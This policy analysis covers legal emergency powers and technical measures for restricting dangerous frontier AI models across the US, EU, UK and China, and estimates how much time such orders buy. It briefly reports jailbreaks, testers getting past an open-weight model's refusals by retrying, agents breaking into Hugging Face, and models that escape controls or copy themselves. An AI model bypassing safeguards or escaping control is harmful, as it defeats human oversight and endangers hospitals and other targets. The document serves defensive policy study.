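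A judge who reviews an order should see the same evidence as the secretary, including secret evidence, and the developer's cleared staff should see as much of it as possible. The judge should also be able to narrow the order. If the evidence concerns only hacking, for example, the judge could keep the dangerous functions switched off and restore the rest of the service that day.

The FRONTIER Act gives the secretary three days to send an order and its reasons to four congressional committees. The Kill Switch Act also requires a report but sets no deadline, so a secretary could send it long after the matter was over. Members of Congress cannot lift an order, but they can hold hearings and cut budgets. They can also compare orders across companies, which a judge hearing a single case may be unable to do. This oversight works best when the president's opponents control at least one chamber,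 so each committee's minority members should receive everything the majority receives.

Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the emergency section of the FRONTIER Act offers compensation. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property for public use, but courts are reluctant to treat a temporary restriction as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An AI developer would probably need a statute that provides compensation to recover its losses.

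The government should not compensate developers for every shutdown, because a company that releases a dangerous model should bear the cost of stopping it. Compensation makes more sense when a court finds that officials had no credible evidence or acted for another purpose. If a model earned $10 million a day, an 18-day shutdown would cost its developer $180 million in revenue, 18 times CAISI's annual budget. An agency that had to pay compensation from its own budget might not act even on good evidence, so the money should come from the general treasury, with a cap. Customers who lost a service they depended on should also be able to claim.

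A drafter could combine these protections in one clause:

> An order takes effect when the Secretary serves it, with a short statement of the evidence and of what the developer must do to have it lifted. It lapses after seven days unless a federal judge finds that credible evidence supports it and extends it, to no more than 30 days in total. The Secretary shall send each order to Congress within three days. If the court finds that the Secretary lacked credible evidence or acted for a purpose other than preventing the stated danger, the United States shall compensate the developer and its customers for direct losses, up to a fixed limit.

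Seven days is short but workable for a reported jailbreak. Government testers could reproduce it in the first two days and try it on rival models, the developer could respond by the fourth day, and a judge could hear both sides on the sixth. Seven days is too short for new laboratory work on pathogens, so the judge would have to rely on existing tests. If those tests were inconclusive, the judge could extend the order for a limited time and require the government to report new results before asking for more. A dishonest secretary could still use this clause to shut down a model for a week, which would be a real harm, but a much smaller one than the 45-day shutdown possible under the FRONTIER Act.

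## Emergency powers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

The European Union already has the kind of law that the US Congress is still debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose AI model or take it off the European market. Britain would have to rely on a law written for disasters such as floods and terrorist attacks, and China would have to rely on both internet regulation and disaster planning. None of the three appears to have acted against a frontier model because it could help people make weapons or break into networks.

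| | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law | AI Act (2024) | Civil Contingencies Act (2004) | Interim Measures on generative AI (2023), with cybersecurity and emergency law |
| What officials can order | Safer design, limits on supply, withdrawal or recall | Nearly anything an act of Parliament could do, within the UK | Corrections, suspension of a service, blocking of foreign services |
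| Required finding | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" | A serious emergency has begun or is about to, the need is urgent, and other laws may not be enough | A breach of the rules, with no official threshold for weapons capabilities |
| Speed | Days if urgent, otherwise weeks | Hours | Probably hours |
| Time limit | None | 30 days, or about a week without Parliament's approval | None |
| Known use against a frontier model | None | None | None |

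### The AI Act's path from a warning to a recall

The AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Its strictest rules cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models, whose dangers could spread across the EU. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses this risk. Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains, so a French or German regulator cannot order a recall under them. The Commission enforces them through its AI Office.

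A panel of independent scientists advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert", with reasons, if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. An alert can start a case, but the Commission can also start one without it. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask the developer for documents, such as test results, and set a deadline. The AI Office can then evaluate the model, with or without independent experts. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the office request access through the developer's online interface or by other technical means, including source code. CAISI has no comparable right in the United States.

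Finally, the Commission can ask the developer to comply with the act, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also aims to disable copies that customers already have. The two are nearly the same for an online service. Neither can disable weights that people have already downloaded.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can request mitigation measures only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restricting or recalling a model doesn't mention an evaluation. Read literally, the article would let the Commission take a model off the market on less evidence than it needs to request mitigation. EU courts would probably expect strong evidence anyway, because they require official measures to be proportionate. But the wording could help in an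 emergency, because officials could restrict a model after reproducing a jailbreak and finish the evaluation later.

The Commission can complete this sequence in days only if it takes such shortcuts. Suppose it learns of a serious jailbreak on 1 February 2027. It gives the developer a week to send documents, then tests the model for two weeks, until 22 February. Under an EU product-safety rule that the AI Act incorporates, the developer then normally gets at least ten working days to respond, so the restriction could begin on 8 March, five weeks after the Commission learned of the jailbreak. The same rule lets officials skip this step if the matter is too urgent. The Commission could then demand access on the first day, test for three or four days and request a restriction within the week.

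A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, 3% is about 11 days of revenue, or about 55 days of European sales if a fifth of its revenue comes from the EU. The maximum fine would therefore exceed the sales lost by obeying a restriction of a few weeks. But the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply before fining it, and the act has no daily fines for developers of general-purpose models. A large company would probably comply anyway to avoid a public fight with its regulator, but a small foreign developer with no assets in Europe might not.

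The act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers a commercial model that is good at designing weapons, because the model is also sold for other purposes. If a company sold one version of a model to the public and another only to a defence ministry, the Commission could have the public version withdrawn while the ministry kept using its own. The exclusion reflects the member states' responsibility for national security. The Commission has no intelligence agency, so it would learn that a terrorist group was using a model only if a national government chose to tell it.

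The act gives the Commission little power over models that a developer only tests internally, because it does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. One of the models behind July's break-in at Hugging Face was unreleased, so the Commission could not have recalled it.

The Commission appears not to have restricted or recalled any model since August. It can request documents without a public announcement, so it may have looked into GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI itself had rated Critical for cyberattacks and released a month after the powers took effect.

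### Britain's emergency law and the proposed kill switch

Britain has no statute on frontier AI, and UK AISI can test models but cannot restrict them. In an emergency, ministers would probably turn to Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets the government make temporary regulations that can do nearly anything an act of Parliament could. The monarch formally makes these regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting would cause serious delay. Within hours, the government could order British data centres to stop running a model, tell internet providers to block it, and forbid people in the country to use it.

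The conditions are strict. An event or situation must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism must threaten serious damage to its security. The need for regulations must be urgent, existing laws must be too slow or possibly too weak, and each measure must be proportionate to the danger. Attackers using a model to shut down hospitals would qualify. A new jailbreak that might help somebody make a pathogen in six months is a harder case. Ministers could argue that it meets the threshold, but this would stretch a law that Parliament wrote for more visible disasters.

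Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. They end after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. A good American power might use similar periods, with a judge in place of Parliament. The maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months, which is a weak deterrent for a large company. The government chose other legislation over Part 2 even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it would probably hesitate to use Part 2 for the first time over a disputed test result.

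Members of Parliament have tried to create a more specific power by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would also make certain data centres essential services with security duties, according to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*. UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* sets out the most detailed version, which a Labour MP proposed with supporters from several parties. A minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, after finding reasonable grounds to believe three things:

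- someone or something has compromised an important computer network, or disrupted its operation;
- an AI system in a data centre caused or contributed to this;
- the result is a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life or large-scale disruption of essential services.

The amendment covers practical preparation unusually well. Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, take part in regular exercises, and report on what went wrong before they reopened. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of an order. If officials themselves closed premises or switched off systems, the operator could go to the High Court, which could cancel the requirements or award compensation.

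However, the amendment's trigger is too narrow to cover weapons. The minister could not act against a model that teaches people to make nerve agents, because such a model does not compromise a network. The amendment also only allows ministers to create the power later through regulations, so nobody could order a shutdown until they did.

The House of Commons evidently did not adopt the idea, since in September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar "kill switch" in the House of Lords. The government rejected it, and LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that blocking models in the UK "would not prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". This is true of attackers abroad, but it is a poor argument against blocking a model that someone is using to plan an attack from inside Britain, or a dangerous model running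 in a British data centre.

In early September, ministers were exploring narrower powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a critical opinion piece, says the amendment would let officials inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their products, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer could fall under the law merely because a British energy company used its model.

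As Smith describes it, the clause would mainly help the government get evidence. That would be useful because British testers currently depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, but ministers who found a dangerous model would still need another power to stop it. Lord Tarassenko has separately proposed amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

### China's four phases

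Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. Officials have used this system for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe how AI became part of it in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. In February 2025, a new national emergency plan included AI security, earthquakes and infectious diseases in its list of dangers that need wide monitoring and prevention. Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Listing AI security does not by itself give any official the power to switch off a model, nor does it define how dangerous a model must be to justify doing so.

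The most specific document is a voluntary guide that TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued in September 2025. It applies the four phases to generative AI and sorts incidents, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity.

Since August 2023, binding rules in China have required companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before launch. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules and have foreign services blocked. China therefore has a form of pre-release approval for public chatbots, but the assessment mainly checks whether a model's answers are politically acceptable, fair and reliable, so a model that is good at designing pathogens could still pass.

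Zhang and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in November 2025, propose to fill the first two phases with compulsory versions of the if-then commitments that leading American companies have made. Each developer would have to plan safeguards for each dangerous capability in advance and test its models regularly. The government has not adopted this proposal. The paper also lists possible measures for the other two phases:

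| Phase | What the authorities have adopted | What Zhang and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Compulsory assessment of public services, mainly of content; advice on preparing for incidents | Compulsory capability thresholds with safeguards planned for each |
| Monitoring and early warning | Advice to monitor a model's inputs and outputs | Regular capability tests, including trials of uplift, and a watch for models that copy themselves |
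| Response and rescue | Power to suspend a service; advice on handling incidents | Quick repairs, and limits on public and internal access to very dangerous models |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Advice to review the response | Investigations that assign no blame, and regular exercises |

Making the tests compulsory would be a significant change. Seventeen Chinese companies promised in December 2024 to assess their models before release, but a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that only three of thirteen developers had published risk results. Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have written "red lines" for biological and cyber dangers that regulators could adapt.

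The proposal gives much less detail on how to stop a model. Zhang and colleagues compare their approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They recommend limits on access to dangerous models without saying which official would impose them, on what evidence or for how long. Chinese regulators may see little need for such detail because they already have broad discretion, but a company could not know when to expect an order or how to get it lifted.

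The emphasis on prevention also makes sense because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. The 2023 rules cover services offered to the public in China, so a developer that only releases weights for download abroad may not need an assessment. Suspending the developer's own chatbot later would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

The closest precedent came in early 2026, when OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Central regulators moved swiftly to restrict it at state-owned companies and government agencies, after warnings that it could delete important data or fall under an attacker's control. No one could recall the software, so regulators limited who could use it. Such limits work against accidents at organisations that follow the rules, but they would do little to stop a criminal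 who has a copy.

### Models that cross borders

Suppose a criminal in Brazil uses an American model, running on servers in Virginia, to attack a hospital in Leeds. British ministers could block the model in Britain, but this would take it away from the hospital's security staff and leave the attacker unaffected. Withdrawing the model from the EU market would not affect him either. Only the developer or the US government could cut him off quickly, so Britain would have to persuade one of them to do it.

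Foreign customers also depend on the United States for access to models, and they lost access to Fable 5 because of the American order against it. Smith argues that Britain, which has no comparable models of its own, should avoid rules that make developers reluctant to offer theirs. She cites research that found developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI statute, so other rules or commercial priorities must explain much of its 7%. An emergency power that officials rarely use should add little to such delays, but compulsory testing of every model could add more.

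Governments can learn late about incidents involving models built in an allied country, as Australia did after the Medicare intrusion. The United States and China have much less reason to trust each other, and their talks on AI emergencies have moved slowly. Presidents Xi and Biden backed an emergency channel in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). When delegations met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side treated runaway AI as a theoretical problem and turned the conversation to export controls. In November 2024, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. Officials revived the idea of a channel in May 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

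On 25 September, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents and hold a regular dialogue. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day in almost the same words, but used "AI" where the White House had used "super intelligence", according to quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The announcement did not specify a starting date, which incidents would count, or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

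Progress since then has been mostly verbal. Before he travelled to China in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as an aim of the talks, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said afterwards they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement covers how armies use AI, so it would not help either country stop a model that assists terrorists. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working. The two presidents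 are due to meet again in mid-December.

Each government must learn of incidents at home before it can use the channel to warn the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both countries first need to make large developers report serious incidents. Since November 2025, China has required major cybersecurity incidents to be reported within hours, though the rules were not written for AI. The United States has only state laws and voluntary guidance for AI developers.

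The two sides also need to agree on a threshold. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Triolo's is better for early warning. If it led to too many messages, technical staff could handle the minor ones and alert political leaders only to attacks on hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems.

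A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who already exchange routine test messages might be more willing than a minister to answer during a political dispute.

Detailed warnings about weapons capabilities can also be dangerous in themselves. If American officials told China exactly how a jailbreak worked, they might give Chinese intelligence a new way to attack American networks. A warning could instead name the affected model, the systems at risk and the signs of an attack in progress, without describing the jailbreak or the exploit. The receiving government could then protect its hospitals, but would have to trust the sender to fix the model.

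## Choosing a measure and estimating the time it buys

An official with the evidence and the legal power to restrict a model must still decide what to order. Most of the options are milder than switching the model off, and some protect the people or computers that attackers might use the model against, without restricting the model itself. The choice depends partly on how long a restriction will matter. Once attackers can get the same help from another model, an order against the first one mainly burdens its honest users.

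### From a repaired filter to isolated weights

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists steps that a developer can take after releasing a model, from blocking individual users to cutting power to the machines that run it. An official could order most of these steps, along with measures for models not yet released. The times below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Danger it addresses | How soon it works | Who is harmed | How to undo it |
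|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a safeguard | A known jailbreak, or a filter that someone left off | Hours to switch a filter on, weeks to train a new one | Users whose harmless requests the filter blocks | Loosen the filter |
| Monitor more closely | People who keep trying to get dangerous help; agents that attack without instruction | Hours or days | Users who lose privacy | Stop monitoring and delete the records |
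| Check identities | Banned users who return under new names | Days or weeks | People who lack documents or will not show them | Drop the check, though the provider may keep the data |
| Admit approved users only | Misuse by strangers of a model that defenders need | A day if a list exists, otherwise weeks | Everyone not on the list, especially small organisations | Widen the list |
| Withdraw one capability | A danger confined to one function, such as writing exploits | Hours or days | Specialists who use that function | Switch it back on |
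| Suspend the service | A danger that nobody can yet confine | Hours | All customers | Restart it, though some customers will have left |
| Stop internal use or training | A model that escapes its controls, misuse by staff, or a training run that may produce a dangerous capability | Minutes or hours | The developer and its researchers | Resume from the last saved copy |
| Secure or isolate the weights | Theft or escape | Hours to disconnect machines, months to build strong security | Staff, and customers if the same machines run the service | Reconnect the machines |

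After the order against Fable 5, for example, Anthropic switched the model off within seven hours but needed up to 18 days to have a better filter ready.

The table lists the measures roughly from least to most disruptive, but the most disruptive one is not always the most useful. For example, suspending a service does not stop a thief who has already copied the model's weights from using them. Officials should usually order better security for the weights on the first day, even though it comes last in the table, because it disrupts customers little.

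California's proposal would limit officials to the least restrictive measure that works, which depends on the method of attack. One measure O'Brien and colleagues include is a limit on how many requests a user can make per hour. This would slow someone running thousands of automated break-ins but be useless against someone who needs one answer about a nerve agent. Cutting a model off from the internet and other tools would hamper a cyberattack much more than it would a person who only wants advice.

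Some mild measures also need preparation. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June, and Mondaq reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect this information. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company limiting requests for everyone except customers it approved in advance, such as emergency services and energy companies. This requires a list of approved customers, and a government that starts writing one during the emergency will probably leave out somebody important.

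Officials can start with a crude measure and replace it with a more precise one. Suppose a service earns $10 million a day, a tenth of it from cybersecurity work. Suspending the whole service for 18 days would cost the developer $180 million. If officials instead suspended the whole service for three days while testers identified the dangerous functions, and then kept only the cybersecurity functions off for the other 15 days, the cost would be $45 million ($30 million plus $15 million).

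O'Brien and colleagues warn that shutting down a model could cause deaths in some industries, and they recommend that developers arrange a fallback for customers in advance. The obvious fallback is the previous model, but it may have the same weakness, so someone has to test it before customers switch.

### Patching, screening and medicine

Sometimes a government can do more by protecting the target than by restricting the model. Amazon's researchers used Fable 5 to find several software flaws, but at least three other models could find the same ones. Attackers could still use those models after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Fixing the flaws would have protected people whichever model an attacker used.

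Patching takes time, however. IT staff often have to test a patch in case it crashes their systems, and may have to shut machines down to install it, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Most attacks therefore use flaws that are already known. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by the credit-rating company Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch.

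A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits from eight of them. It also built eight exploits from 21 patches for the core of Windows. The first demonstration of a Windows flaw took 31 minutes, and the slowest of the eight full exploits took about 5.7 hours.

Attackers no longer need a restricted model to turn software fixes into exploits. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model used Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users, and produced working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Software makers should therefore deliver a fix as soon as they publish it, and officials should not announce a flaw before its fix is available.

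For biological weapons, the closest equivalent to patching is screening orders for synthetic DNA. Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence usually has to buy DNA, and the companies that make it can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Screening works whether the buyer got instructions from an American model, a Chinese one or a textbook. In an emergency, a government could require every supplier to hold orders related to one family of viruses until a person had reviewed them. The reviews could start within days and would mostly inconvenience laboratories that study those viruses.

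An attacker can evade screening by splitting an order among several companies, buying a machine that makes DNA, or disguising the sequence. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

Medical countermeasures, such as vaccines, drugs and masks, limit the damage if everything else fails, and most of them also help in natural outbreaks. But new ones are slow to develop. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international vaccine fund, wants to shorten this to 100 days for the next new threat. Antidotes to nerve agents must already be in the hospital, because victims can die within minutes.

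An order against the developer is more useful when there is no particular target to protect. Mythos Preview, for example, found thousands of unknown flaws, and nobody could have fixed them all in a week. An order is also more useful when only one company has the capability, because attackers can't get it elsewhere. In such cases, a government can use the order to delay attackers while defenders work. Staged access does this by giving defenders the model first.

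### Staged access to Mythos, GPT-5.6 and Astra

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving a group of large technology companies access to Mythos Preview, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

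Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reporting.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic says that publishing details would endanger users who have not yet installed the patches. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of unpatched flaws, but not the number of flaws each partner has fixed. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. UK AISI's tests suggest that it was at least better at carrying out whole attacks.

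By November the gap between findings and fixes had grown. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings in open-source software and that its public register marked 217 as fixed. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, compared the register with its state on 8 September and found that Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes in eight weeks.

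The 217 fixes understate what the project achieved. Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than that in a single version of Firefox, so the register evidently omits much of the partners' own work. VulnCheck counted 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic, found that attackers had exploited only two, and concluded that the danger was exaggerated. But one would expect few attacks if defenders found and fixed the flaws first.

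VulnCheck's criticism of the workload is more convincing. By 8 October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws, and had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports through the project. Of the 34 he had assessed or begun to assess by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor. This is a small sample from one well-checked program, but volunteers are clearly doing work that Anthropic lacked the staff to do.

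Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) praised Anthropic's restraint but pointed out that it was voluntary, so the next developer could release a similar model to everyone. Others wanted the project to grow faster. Anton Leicht, in *Locked Down*, says that the government stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access, though the company later added 150.

At the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers for 12 days while officials considered security concerns. It is not publicly known whether this prevented any harm. Defenders probably gained little, because maintainers needed more than 12 days on average to patch one serious flaw. Sam Altman objected to the government choosing OpenAI's customers, and his objection had some merit because the approved companies gained a commercial advantage over their rivals.

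OpenAI restricted Astra's functions as well as its users, reserving the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. This harmed far fewer customers than withholding the whole model would have, but it relies on safeguards to keep everyone else from using those functions. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of prohibited cyber requests.

Glasswing's approach is safer if the partners are trustworthy, but it leaves out most organisations that need protection. A small hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it cannot use the model to check its own software. A government that limits access should also pay for specialists to check the systems of hospitals, water companies and small banks without access.

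### Weights and developers beyond an order's reach

None of the measures in the table can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded or stolen. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their proposals for this reason.

Safeguards built into an open-weight model are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, sometimes refused cyber tasks when UK AISI tested it, but the testers usually got past the refusals by trying a few more times. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that the model was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks but helped with them without resistance.

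Cost will not stop many attackers either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a long attempt to attack one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far as the others, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

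A government can make a stolen model harder to use. The largest models need powerful computers, so the government could order cloud companies to shut down any copies they find. It could also ask websites to stop distributing the weights. These measures would deter casual users and give the police more time, but they would not stop a foreign intelligence service or a criminal who rents computers in a country that ignores the order.

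Foreign developers create the same problem even without theft, because an American order cannot require Z.ai or Moonshot to withhold their next models. The US government could persuade China to impose that requirement, but only if Chinese officials also considered the models dangerous.

### How much time an order buys

If equally capable open-weight models appear *L* months after a capability first appears, and an order takes effect *d* months after that first appearance, the order buys at most *L* − *d* months. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, based on an index that combines many tests of general capability. With that lag, an order that took effect one month after a capability appeared would buy at most about three months.

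The lag in hacking ability seems to be a little longer. UK AISI matched each new open-weight model with an older closed model of similar ability. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a longer simulated attack, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research estimated a similar lag of about 5.7 months, and in October Epoch AI estimated a cyber lag of six to seven months.

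| Estimate | What it measures | Lag in months | Months bought by an order after one month | Months bought by an order after three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber only | 4 to 7 | 3 to 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber only | 6 to 7 | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |

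These estimates do not show a clear trend. UK AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk from between 6 and 10 months in 2025, while Epoch's estimates of the general lag rose slightly. The two organisations use different tests, so the difference between UK AISI's July range and Epoch's October range does not mean that the lag grew. None of the estimates measures help with biological or chemical weapons.

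If Astra's capabilities spread within the time range UK AISI estimates, open-weight models would match them between January and April 2027. An order against Astra in early December 2026 would then have gained one to four months. But UK AISI warns that its estimate may not hold for sudden jumps in capability such as Mythos Preview, and Astra was another large jump.

The calculation gives a maximum because attackers may steal the weights, or a rival company may release an equally capable service with poor safeguards. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, so an order against Anthropic alone could have gained only weeks. Open-weight models have also sometimes caught up faster than the average lag.

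Acting before release may gain more time than the formula suggests. Other developers can distil a model once they can query it, so keeping it private could slow them down. An order issued a month after release cannot undo distillation that has already happened.

Suppose a cyber capability appears on 1 February 2027, the government restricts the model on 1 March, and open-weight models catch up on 1 June. Defenders have 92 days from the restriction. In the first week, the developer should secure the weights and give approved defenders access, while officials list the systems whose failure could kill people. If defenders confirm the worst flaws by 15 March and take two weeks to write patches, the patches will be ready by 29 March.

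That leaves 64 days to install the patches. If organisations take the usual three months, they will finish on 29 June, four weeks too late. The government would need to help hospitals and utilities install patches faster, and disconnect machines that nobody can patch in time.

Checking the findings could take even longer. Anthropic reviewed about 6,000 possible flaws in the six months after Glasswing began, or roughly 1,000 a month. At that rate, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years. Mythos Preview rated about 27% of the flaws it had found by May as serious. If the same share of the remainder is serious, reviewing only those would take about six months, and the company would need twice as many reviewers to finish in three. A government could hire those reviewers before an emergency and pay maintainers to write the patches.

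For a biological danger, three months would be enough to tighten DNA screening and distribute existing drugs, but not to develop a new vaccine, even if the 100-day goal were met. So work on vaccines for the most likely virus families has to begin before any model crosses a threshold.

If the lag fell to one month, an order that took a month to arrive would give defenders no extra time, and officials should put nearly all their effort into patches and other defences. If the lag rose to ten months, the same order would give defenders nine months, enough for most organisations to install patches at their usual pace and replace some old equipment. A government can do little about the lag, but each week it saves in reaching a decision gives defenders another week.

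Officials should reconsider the order when open-weight models catch up to the restricted model. After that, the order may do more to keep the model from defenders than to keep the capability from attackers. A restriction could still be worthwhile if the online service is much easier for novices to use, but officials should have to show that with a test.

### Leicht's argument about open-weight models

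Supporters of a release ban stress that nobody can recall published weights. Leicht, an AI policy researcher, expects governments to restrict open-weight models for this reason once the dangers become visible, however strong the case for openness. The government let Fable 5 return because Anthropic could show that its filters worked. Developers of open-weight models cannot offer the same assurance, because anyone can remove such filters or retrain the model.

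He does not welcome this. He says he would accept much more misuse if more of the world could benefit from the best models, and he fears that security agencies will gain too much power. But he thinks supporters of open source will lose if they repeat old arguments about software security. He wants them to look for ways to remove dangerous capabilities so that nobody can easily train them back in, and for tests that would prove it.

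Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says open models are valuable to defenders. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can. Patching is slow, which supports Papadatos's view, but a hospital without access to restricted models may still be better off with an open model than with none.

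Another reply is that open-weight models are more reliable. UK AISI notes that users can run them privately and that no provider can change or withdraw them. Foreign companies that lost access to Fable 5 overnight have good reason to value this.

Leicht is right that filters cannot make published weights safe. His prediction is less certain, because a government can restrict its own developers much more easily than foreign ones. If the United States banned American open-weight models while the leading Chinese ones remained available, the lag and the time gained from an emergency order would barely change.

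His research proposal looks more promising for biology than for hacking. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and UK AISI removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of small models. The models still lacked this knowledge after considerable retraining, although they could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A developer could leave out much of virology without making a model worse at most other work, but hacking is harder to separate from programming. Anthropic's chief science officer said, according to ARI, that Mythos's hacking ability did not come from special training and was one of many areas in which the model surpassed its predecessors.

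## Why officials may be slow to act

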